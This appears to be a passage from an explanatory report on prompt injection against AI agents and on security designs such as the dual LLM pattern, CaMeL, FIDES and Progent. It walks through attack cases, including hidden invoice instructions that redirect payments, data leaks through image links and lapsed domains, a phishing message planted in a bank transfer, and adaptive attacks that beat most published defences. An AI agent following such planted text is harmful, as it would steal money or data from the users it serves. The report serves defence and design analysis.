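# When to accept a weaker AI system in exchange for structural security guarantees

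## What deployers are choosing between

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and acts through tools such as email, a browser, code or a payment system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and bears the consequences, rather than the laboratory that trained the model. Deployers can often choose between a more capable system that will probably resist attack and a less capable one whose design makes certain harms impossible. The choice matters mostly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

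### How a planted instruction becomes an action

An AI finance assistant at a mid-sized company might read incoming email, look up customer and supplier records, send messages, and set up payments. Each morning, a clerk asks it to handle the routine emails in the inbox. The software around the model fetches the new emails and pastes their text into the model's context, the running document from which the model produces its next output. That document then contains both the clerk's request and all the text that strangers emailed overnight.

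One of the emails is an invoice. It contains an instruction, in white type on a white background below the visible text, to update the supplier's bank details as a priority. If the model treats that instruction as part of its job, it produces a tool call, a short structured request to change the account number on file. The software carries out the call with the clerk's permissions, and the next payment goes to the attacker without anyone having stolen a password or broken into a server.

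Attackers are sending emails very like this one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Barracuda. One example is an invoice with a hidden instruction telling the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changes a vendor's payment details. That attacker still needed an employee to wire the money, but an assistant with a payment tool could send it without one. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000 that the firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. They went mostly to financial controllers and carried invisible instructions for any email agent that read them.

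*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why even a capable model can fall for such an attack. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which favours the same explanation. Databases once had a similar problem, since attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Engineers fixed this by setting the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so that the input can never count as a command. A language model has no equivalent place for a barrier, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both just text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into using them. His rule for estimating the damage is to assume the attacker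 has direct access to every tool the model can call.

A security claim is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a description of who is attacking and what they can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model that most of this literature uses. The deployer's instructions and the user's requests are trusted, while emails, web pages, files, tool results, saved memory and messages from other agents are untrusted. The attacker writes at least one of the untrusted sources, knows what defences are in place, and can keep refining the attack, but cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules.

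This fits the finance assistant well, because the clerk already has all the access the assistant has and gains nothing by attacking it. It fits less well when a member of the public is talking to a shop's chatbot. It also fails without warning if the clerk pastes a stranger's text into a request, because the system will treat that text as the clerk's own.

### Where the line between guarantee and probability falls

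Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. Examples are training the model to resist attacks, warning it in its prompt and filtering its inputs. A deterministic defence uses design choices to ensure that a particular attack fails even though the model is unpredictable. More generally, such a defence provides a structural guarantee. This is a security property that code, hardware or missing permissions enforce, and it holds however the model behaves, within stated assumptions. Three ordinary controls show how clean this distinction is.

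A filter that blocks 99% of planted instructions is a probabilistic defence, so an attacker can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Someone who sends a hundred independent variants has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of getting at least one through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, similarly criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

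Real attempts aren't independent, so the risk may rise more slowly than that formula implies. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been about 99%. A 63% success rate is still bad for a deployer whose inbox accepts messages from anyone.

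Newer models resist prompt injection far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Willison quotes a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's three then-current models. He wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved.

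A zero like that is strong evidence, but it isn't a guarantee. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The evaluation used 72 scenarios, and if those are the independent sample, the upper limit is nearer 4%. Neither figure covers new attacks that the testers didn't try. A deployer may still reasonably judge that the odds of a successful attack are low enough to accept.

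A deployer could instead remove the filter and take away the assistant's tools for sending email and making payments. Planted text can't make the assistant call a tool it doesn't have, so this guarantee is structural. But it doesn't stop data from leaking through the assistant's answers. If an answer contains an image whose web address belongs to the attacker, the user's browser will fetch the image and send the attacker whatever data the address encodes. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, that let a single email make it leak data without the user clicking anything. The attack got past an injection filter and a control that removed suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the security policy allowed. Aim Labs found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it before any known exploitation.

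Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes a similar vulnerability in an agent that works with customer records. Attackers could plant instructions in a public enquiry form, and the system was allowed to send data to a domain whose registration had lapsed, which anyone could have bought cheaply. The control was ordinary deterministic code that worked as written, but it relied on an assumption that was no longer true. Salesforce's fix was also structural. It blocked output to untrusted addresses and took the domain back.

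An assistant that cannot send data anywhere can still do harm through the person reading its answers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, put an instruction in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant presented a phishing message as a request to log in again, and its missing permissions did not prevent this. Their company sells security monitoring for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but the attack worked against an assistant that already had guardrails.

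Human approval is the hardest control to classify. Suppose the payment system rejects every transfer that a clerk hasn't approved. This is a structural guarantee that no payment goes out without approval, but stopping fraudulent payments still depends on what the clerk notices. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. Microsoft's guidance for developers treats approval as the last line of defence.

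The label "secure by design" applies to a specific property, never to a whole product. A deployer can check the claim "This agent cannot change a supplier's bank details, provided the records system enforces its permissions", but not the claim "This agent is secure by design".

### Three different things people mean by "weaker"

Discussions of this trade often run together systems that are weaker in quite different ways and that protect against different threats.

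A deployer may accept a smaller or older model, usually to run it on its own or dedicated machines. Self-hosting keeps customer records from going to an outside provider, which can be decisive for a hospital or a ministry. By itself, it does nothing to stop prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on a single processor of their own, and attackers hijacked it in 25.8% of cases when it had no defence. A hijacked self-hosted model can still email the customer list to a stranger if it has an email tool.

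The deployer can instead keep a strong model and put it in a restrictive design, for instance one that separates the model choosing the actions from the model reading untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a tool call that changes something or sends data out. This approach targets injection but can still leave gaps. In some of their designs, a planted instruction cannot add a new email to the agent's plan but can alter the text of one the user asked for. If the strong model belongs to an outside provider, the provider also still receives the data.

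The remaining option is a strong model with fewer tools or no network access. Removing a permission blocks the harmful actions that depend on it, whatever their cause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant with full command of a computer might delete many files by mistake, even without an attacker. An assistant without permission to delete files can't do so by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. It can still make errors within the permissions it keeps, such as paying a genuine invoice twice.

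| What the deployer gives up | Prompt injection | Data going to an outside provider | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model strength (small, self-hosted) | No guarantee | Prevented, if the deployer controls the machines | No guarantee |
| Freedom of design (strong model, restricted) | Planted text cannot trigger the actions the design rules out | No guarantee if the provider hosts the model | Little protection |
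| Tools or network (strong model, fewer permissions) | Prevented for the missing actions only | No guarantee if the provider hosts the model | Prevented for the missing actions only |

A deployer can combine these guarantees, and it is sensible to use a small model with no network access and only two tools. But each guarantee has to be argued for separately. A bank that moves to a self-hosted model to satisfy its data-protection officer is no better protected against malicious instructions hidden in an invoice.

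### How researchers measure the trade

The choice depends mostly on two measures. The task completion rate, which the papers call utility, is the share of legitimate tasks an agent finishes. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Neither is much use alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

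Both usually come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office built for the purpose. It has four settings: a workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The settings contain 97 user tasks in total, such as paying the bill in a named file. Each setting also has a handful of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases. In each case, the planted text is somewhere an outsider could realistically have put it, in an email body or a web page, and the agent receives it in the result of a tool call.

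Ordinary code then inspects the simulated world to see whether the bill got paid and whether money reached the attacker. The designers avoided using another language model as judge because a good injection might fool the judge as well. They report task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and attack success. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a larger version with over 900 combinations of task and attack.

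A model can have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as they did at other tasks. A deployer who picks a small model for its low attack success rate may therefore be getting a less capable model, not a more secure one.

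AgentDojo also makes rigid designs look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan, and an average task takes about three and a half steps. Its emails and web pages rarely contain instructions the agent ought to follow, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. An agent that ignores every instruction it reads can therefore look both safe and useful. Fixed attacks also make defences look stronger than they are, because they test resistance only to attacks somebody has already written. Neither rate captures approval load, the number of times a person has to approve an action before the agent's tasks get done, so a design can score well by leaving the hard decisions to the clerk.

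The question for a deployer is when it is worth giving up completed tasks in order to make a particular harm impossible instead of merely unlikely. There are three main answers:

- Restrict the agent first, because no current model can promise to ignore planted text.
- Use the strongest model and surround it with layered defences, because attacks on the best models now rarely succeed and restrictions cost useful work.
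- Improve the design, because most of the cost comes from crude restrictions and better ones can remove it.

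## How restricted agents get their guarantees

An unrestricted agent reads untrusted material in the same context in which it chooses consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something or send data out. A restricted agent's design limits what untrusted material can make it do. A sample request from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues shows the difference. Ana asks an assistant that can read and write her email and calendar to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Anyone who can send Ana an invitation can put text in her calendar. Suppose one of today's entries comes from an attacker, Eve, who used its description to instruct the assistant to forward Ana's inbox to Eve.

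If the agent is unrestricted, the inbox's safety depends on whether the model recognizes this attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that leave the model only part of that judgment, or none of it. Every design still leaves Eve something she can do and also blocks some legitimate requests.

### Fixing the actions in advance

In the strictest design, the action selector, the model matches the request to an action on a list that developers wrote beforehand, and it never sees what the action returns. Here the list would need an action like "email today's calendar to my manager". Ordinary software then fetches the entries, pastes them into a template and sends them to the address in the staff directory. Eve's instruction reaches John as a strange line in an email, and Ana's assistant never reads it, though John's assistant might. But Ana's assistant can do only what its developers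 anticipated. It can't handle "send John my schedule but leave out anything personal", because no model may look at the entries to judge which ones are personal.

Plan-then-execute lets the model write its own list of actions, as long as it finishes the list before it reads any untrusted text. Ana's request needs two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John's address with the body left blank. The model fills in the body after reading the calendar, so Eve can rewrite the body completely. John might get a schedule with a false meeting, or a message from Ana's real address asking him to approve a payment. Eve can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes the calls and the address.

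This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted data cannot add to or reorder the actions an agent takes. It doesn't cover the values that go into those actions, so it sometimes provides very little protection. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

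Plan-then-execute also rules out requests where the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as "if two of today's meetings clash, move the later one and tell everyone in it". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such requests to be rare for an email and calendar assistant. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) classified the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that the choice of actions depends on the data in 5% of the email, calendar and file tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Deployers therefore shouldn't assume that such requests are rare in other kinds of work.

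In the map-reduce design, a separate model with no tools reads each calendar entry and returns an answer in a strict format, perhaps a start time, an end time and one of five categories. Ordinary code, or a second model with tools, combines the answers and sends the email. Eve can falsify only her own line of the schedule, which she could do anyway by sending an invitation with the wrong time. If a second model combines the answers, John gets no meeting titles, because a title is free text and could carry an instruction into that model. The assistant also can't do anything that requires reading two entries together, such as spotting that they describe the same meeting.

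It isn't obvious how strict the format has to be. For a coding agent that reads untrusted documentation, one proposal is to pass on only function names of up to 30 characters. In his commentary on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison doubts that even this is safe, since a creative attacker could write a function name that is itself a harmful suggestion.

Context minimisation defends against attacks that arrive in the user's request. Once the model has turned the request into something like a database query, the software deletes the user's words from the context. A malicious customer's message, or text that an honest user pasted in, then can't influence how the model presents the results. This does almost nothing against Eve, whose text arrives with the calendar after the deletion. The answer also can't reflect any part of the request that the query left out, such as "keep it short, he's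 travelling".

### The dual LLM pattern

Most of the later systems build on a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed. It uses two models and an ordinary program. The planner receives the user's request, chooses the actions and has the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. The ordinary program, which Willison calls the controller, carries data between them. Ana's request would go like this:

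1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for today's calendar and names a variable, $VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the entries, stores them, and tells the planner only that $VAR1 is ready.
4. The planner asks for the quarantined model to write up $VAR1 as a schedule.
5. The controller puts the real entries in place of the name, runs the quarantined model, and stores its answer as $VAR2.
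6. The planner asks for an email to John with $VAR2 as the body.
7. The controller fills in the text and sends the email.

The planner never reads either variable, so Eve's instruction never reaches the model that can call the tools. Eve can still put whatever she likes in the schedule, but the quarantined model can leak only what the controller has given it, which here is the calendar and not the inbox.

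Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner sees nothing. If ordinary software can verify that an answer is one of a fixed set of categories, the planner may read it. The assistant can therefore handle "send John my schedule if any of today's meetings is with a customer", although Eve may be able to change the answer. It can't handle "do whatever John asks for in the notes of the ten o'clock meeting", because the planner would have to read the notes.

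Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and worse to use than an ordinary assistant, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. The user can also still be persuaded to leak data. For example, the quarantined model could output private data encoded as gibberish, with a message saying that Ana will see a funny picture if she pastes it into a website.

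### CaMeL and the origin of each value

The dual LLM pattern has another gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind identified in 2025. Suppose Ana doesn't give John's address and the assistant has to find it in today's calendar. The planner can't read the calendar, so it has the quarantined model extract the address. Eve's text causes that model to return her address instead, and the controller sends her the schedule. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the planner chose every action and the actions ran in the right order. The assistant also needs data-flow security, which is control over which values may go into which actions.

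The DeepMind researchers built a system called CaMeL to provide this. It is an example of the sixth design, code-then-execute, in which the planner writes a program. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the program is in a cut-down version of the language Python. For Ana's request it might look like this:

```
entries  = read_calendar("today")
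address  = ask_quarantined("Find John Doe's address", entries, type=Email)
schedule = ask_quarantined("Write up as a schedule", entries, type=Text)
send_email(to=address, body=schedule)
```

A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Outsiders can write to the calendar, so `entries` is untrusted, and so are `address` and `schedule`, which derive from it. Requiring `address` to be a valid email address doesn't help, since Eve's address is valid.

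Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. A sensible policy for email requires the user's approval unless the recipient comes from a trusted source. Here the interpreter stops the call, and Ana sees an address she doesn't recognise. If she had typed John's address in her request, it would have been a fixed value in the program, and the email would have gone out without her approval. In both cases Eve can still falsify the schedule.

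The program can contain loops and conditions, so it is more flexible than a flat list of actions. But the planner can't revise it based on what the tools return, so Ana's assistant still can't do whatever John's notes ask for. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with more flexible designs.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the deployer's own machines. The planner's outside provider then sees Ana's request but not her calendar. The deployer can get part of the benefit of self-hosting and still use a strong model for planning.

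The guarantee depends on several assumptions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's request and doesn't inspect the text it shows to people. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and the paper warns that these rules become duplicated and inconsistent in an organisation with hundreds of tools. Data can still leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page N times, where N is a secret number, anyone with the server's log can learn N by counting the visits, even though N never appeared in a call.

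### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a version of information-flow control, a much older technique that labels data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels along with the data, and checks them before each action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft give the fullest account of the technique for agents and build it into a system called FIDES.

Every piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label is L for public or H for secret (from "low" and "high" confidentiality). The labels have an order, written ⊑, which runs from less restricted to more restricted: T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. Data may go anywhere that accepts its label or a more restricted one. For instance, trusted data can go to a tool that accepts untrusted input, but untrusted data can't go to a tool that requires trusted input.

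Pairing the labels gives four combinations. The least restricted is (T, L), which is trusted and public, and the most restricted is (U, H). Neither (T, H) nor (U, L) is above the other. An ordered set like this, in which any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as restricted as both, is a kind of lattice. That lowest label is their join, written ⊔. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

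ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

So T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. If an agent combines a secret internal report with a public web page, the result has the label (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H), which means it is both untrusted and secret.

FIDES applies this rule to everything in a language model's context, because we can't reliably tell which words influenced the output. If the planner reads one untrusted calendar entry, everything it produces afterwards is untrusted, including its choice of tool calls.

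"Public" and "secret" are too crude for most offices, so FIDES can instead label data with the set of people who may read it. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Removing readers makes a label more restrictive, so S ⊑ R means that everyone in R is also in S.

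The policies use these labels to decide which tool calls may run. Write a call as f^ℓ(a₁^ℓ₁, …, aₙ^ℓₙ), where ℓ is the label on the decision to call the tool f, and ℓᵢ is the label on its i-th argument. The symbol ⊤ stands for the most restricted label, so a condition with ⊤ in one position places no limit there. Kolluri and colleagues state the two main policies as follows:

- **Trusted action:** permit the call only if ℓ ⊑ (T, ⊤), and ℓᵢ ⊑ (T, ⊤) for each argument that has to be trusted. In words, no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call or the arguments that matter.
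- **Permitted flow:** permit a call send(R, d), which sends data d to recipients R, only if ℓ_d ⊑ (⊤, R). In words, everyone who will receive the data is already allowed to read it.

Permitted flow limits where the data can go, though an attacker can still hijack the agent. Trusted action lets secret data leave only when the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues assume that such a decision reflects what the user intended. A deployer can require both policies for a call that sends data out. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential actions in general, but accept either policy for tools that send data.

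**A permitted call.** Suppose Ana's company lets managers read their staff's calendars. Ana and John can read her ordinary entries, and Eve can also read the invitation she wrote. Only Ana and John can read both, so the whole calendar has the label (U, {Ana, John}).

FIDES puts data in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would make the planner's context more restricted. The planner therefore sees only a variable name, and its context stays trusted. The planner has the quarantined model write up the schedule in a second variable, then proposes an email to the address that Ana typed, with that variable as the body. The decision and the recipient are both T. The body is U, but the deployer's policy for this tool requires only the decision and the recipient to be trusted, so the call satisfies trusted action. It also satisfies permitted flow, because John is in {Ana, John}, and FIDES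 sends the email.

**A blocked call.** FIDES also lets the planner open a variable and read it. Suppose it opens the calendar, and Eve's text leads it to try sending her the schedule. The planner's context is now labeled (U, {Ana, John}). FIDES blocks this regardless of what Eve wrote, because the call fails both trusted action (U ⋢ T) and permitted flow (Eve isn't in {Ana, John}).

If the planner had opened the calendar and then proposed the honest email to John, that call would also have failed the trusted action policy, because the labels record only that the model has read untrusted text, not whether the text misled the model. If the deployer requires an email to satisfy only one of the two policies, this one would still go through under permitted flow, since John is allowed to read the calendar. Permitted flow doesn't help with a payment or a deletion, so the agent has to stop or ask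 a person.

The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the type of the answer, which is a middle option between leaving a variable closed and opening it. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry, so a yes/no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A deployer can then allow an untrusted yes or no to influence a consequential action. If Ana asks the assistant to send John her schedule only on days when she has a visitor, Eve can flip the answer and cause or prevent that one email. This is a deliberate exception to the strict policy, and it needs some care because a planner that asks twenty such questions has taken in twenty bits of information that an attacker may control.

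Costa and colleagues prove that this provides a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, written d₁ =_L d₂, and let g be the combined effect of the agent's actions in some run. Explicit secrecy means that g(d₁) =_L g(d₂). The same actions leave the two states looking the same, so the agent doesn't copy any secret value to a place where an outsider can see it.

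But outsiders may learn something by seeing which actions the agent takes. If Ana's assistant emails a client only on days she has a medical appointment, the client can work out when her appointments are. A stronger property called non-interference would prevent this. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read something secret.

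The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, though the email may have been shared more widely. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every system they surveyed under-specifies who assigns the labels and how. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Costa and colleagues also mention marking a document as trusted once it has passed an injection filter. If a deployer does this, the guarantee is only as reliable as the filter.

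### Privilege control at the tool boundary

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), leaves the agent unchanged and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. For Ana's request, one rule would allow reading the calendar for today, and another would allow email to John's address. Ordinary code checks every call. It applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks anything that no rule allows, such as an email to Eve. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

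Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first policy from Ana's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Eve might influence these proposals, so a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares each new policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

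Suppose Ana doesn't give John's address. The first policy might allow a directory lookup and email to anyone in the company, and the agent can narrow this to John's address after the lookup. The guarantee is only as strong as that first policy. If it allowed email to anyone in the world, Eve's text could lead the agent to narrow the policy to Eve's address, and the solver would accept the change. The guarantee also depends on whoever approves expansions of the policy. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver didn't prevent any of them.

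Progent's rules apply to the values in a tool call, not to where those values came from. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) give an example of why the origin matters in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. A user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named repository, or project folder, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Text from the PDFs may go into the body of the report but should never determine which repository receives it. A list of permitted tools and sites can't express this rule, because an attacker's repository would also be on GitHub. Even without an attacker, the agent could choose the wrong repository by mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

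A Progent rule that names the exact repository would prevent both errors, but someone has to know the right value when writing the rule. Zheng and colleagues instead assign each field of a call to one permitted source. When they merged all the sources into a single trusted one, their checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied. This is good evidence that separating the sources is what lets the checker deny these events, although they haven't yet tested the separation against attacks designed to evade it.

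Deployers can add Progent to an existing agent, which is a big practical advantage. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL require rebuilding the agent, and FIDES requires adopting its planner. A company can also give Progent permanent rules, such as a ban on email to outside addresses, that task-specific rules cannot override.

### Plain isolation

The simplest restriction is to take away network access, credentials or the ability to change anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend minimal permissions for every agent, whatever its design. If Ana's assistant has read-only access to her calendar and no access to her email account, it can write out the schedule for Ana to send herself. Eve can distort the draft, but the assistant can't send it to her. This protection doesn't depend on correct labels or on a model writing a good policy. But the assistant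 can't complete any task that needs the missing permission.

Isolation is easy to get slightly wrong. A common command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, so an agent with that command isn't read-only. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a purpose-built search tool. The screen that displays the draft also has to block links and images that could leak data to unapproved sites. Tallam and Miller note that a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message if its sandbox permits outgoing email.

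### Promises, assumptions and omissions

None of these designs guarantees that what the agent writes is true. Eve can put a false meeting in the schedule under nearly all of them. The same problem is more serious for an assistant that pays invoices. If the amount comes from the invoice, the software can pay it or ask a person to approve it, but it can't check whether the amount is right.

Most of these designs also don't prevent mistakes that the agent makes without being attacked. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that the planner in FIDES sometimes saw a large payment, judged it suspicious without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. This didn't violate any policy, because the planner had based its guess only on trusted data.

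| Design | What it promises | What it assumes | What it never promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Text in the data cannot influence the choice of action | Every listed action is safe to run | That the model picks the right action, or that the data it passes on is true |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted data cannot add or reorder actions | The request is clean, and the plan comes first | A correct amount or a true message |
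| Map-reduce | One document cannot affect how the agent treats the others | The format is too strict to carry an instruction | A correct answer about the attacker's own document |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording cannot influence how the model presents results | The query carries no instruction | Protection from text in the results |
| Dual LLM | The planner never reads untrusted free text | The controller has no leaks, and the user pastes in nothing harmful | A true summary or a correct address |
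| CaMeL | Values reach a tool only if the policy accepts their origin and readers | Tags and policies are correct, and the request is clean | A true summary, or secrecy against indirect leaks |
| FIDES | Calls run only if their labels satisfy the policy | Labels and policies are correct, and the tools are trustworthy | A true summary, good judgement, or secrecy about which actions the agent took |
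| Progent | The agent gains no new permissions without approval | The first policy is tight, and the approver is careful | Harmless use of the calls it allows |
| Plain isolation | The agent cannot take the missing action, even by mistake | No other route leads to the same harm | Anything about the permissions that remain |

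## The case for restricting agents first

Every design in the previous section prevents the agent from doing some useful work, so a deployer needs a reason to start with one of them instead of the strongest model available. Supporters of restriction argue that nobody can guarantee a language model will ignore planted text, so it is safer to limit what that text can make the agent do.

The best-known version of this view is the "lethal trifecta", a term that Willison introduced in June 2025 for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

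- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that lets an attacker's text or images reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out

If an agent can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources, and can send information out, an attacker can trick it into fetching private data and sending it to them. GitHub's official connector for agents combined all three abilities in a single tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed what it had found. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the way the agent sends data out. But they can't protect users who mix tools from several suppliers, and Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

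Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work safely. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called a rule from Meta the best practical advice available while no defence is reliable. The shared argument runs roughly as follows:

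1. Language models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data.
2. Attackers adapt to whatever filter or training a defender adds.
3. Some losses are irreversible.
4. So wherever untrusted text, sensitive access and the power to act meet, the deployer should give up one of them.

### No boundary between instructions and data

Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with three older attacks that exploited this same confusion. One is SQL injection, the database attack described earlier. In another, the buffer overflow, an attacker's data spilled into memory that controlled the program. In the third, cross-site scripting, a visitor's text ran as code in someone else's web page. As they point out, engineers contained all three by changing the structure of the system so that data couldn't act as a command, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

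The analogy does not extend to the fix, because ordinary language has no formal grammar that would let software distinguish a command from a value. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that a complete fix exists. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and became rare only after years of breaches led to better defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection, and this time a proper fix may never arrive.

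The older attacks are still a reason to put the defence outside the model. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do.

Even a perfect boundary wouldn't stop every attack, because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, imagines a software package whose setup notes include an instruction to download some files with a second package before running the tests. Steps like this are routine in legitimate packages, but here the second package steals data. He can't see how any safety check on the agent's actions would catch it.

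This premise shows that training and filtering can't guarantee security, and Narisetty and colleagues claim no more than that. It doesn't show that attacks are likely to work, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. People have no perfect boundary either, and companies let them pay invoices. When OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said he wanted users to trust an agent as they would a security-aware colleague, Willison objected that a colleague faces consequences for abusing that trust and an AI system doesn't. His objection applies more to a colleague who is dishonest than to one who is deceived. The case for restricting agents first therefore depends a lot on how often a determined attacker can succeed.

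### Attackers who adapt

The main evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, usually in tests against a fixed set of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The attacker tries a text on the defended system, scores the result, uses the score to write a better text, and then repeats the process. Three kinds of automated method attacked this way, as did more than 500 people in an online competition. The automated attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

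| Type of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (three defences) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective prompt | 95% or more |
| Training (three) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (four) | A separate model screens the text | 71% against one, about 90% or more against the others |
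| Secret knowledge (two) | Runs a hidden test that hijacked models should fail | About 80% against one, up to 95% against the other |

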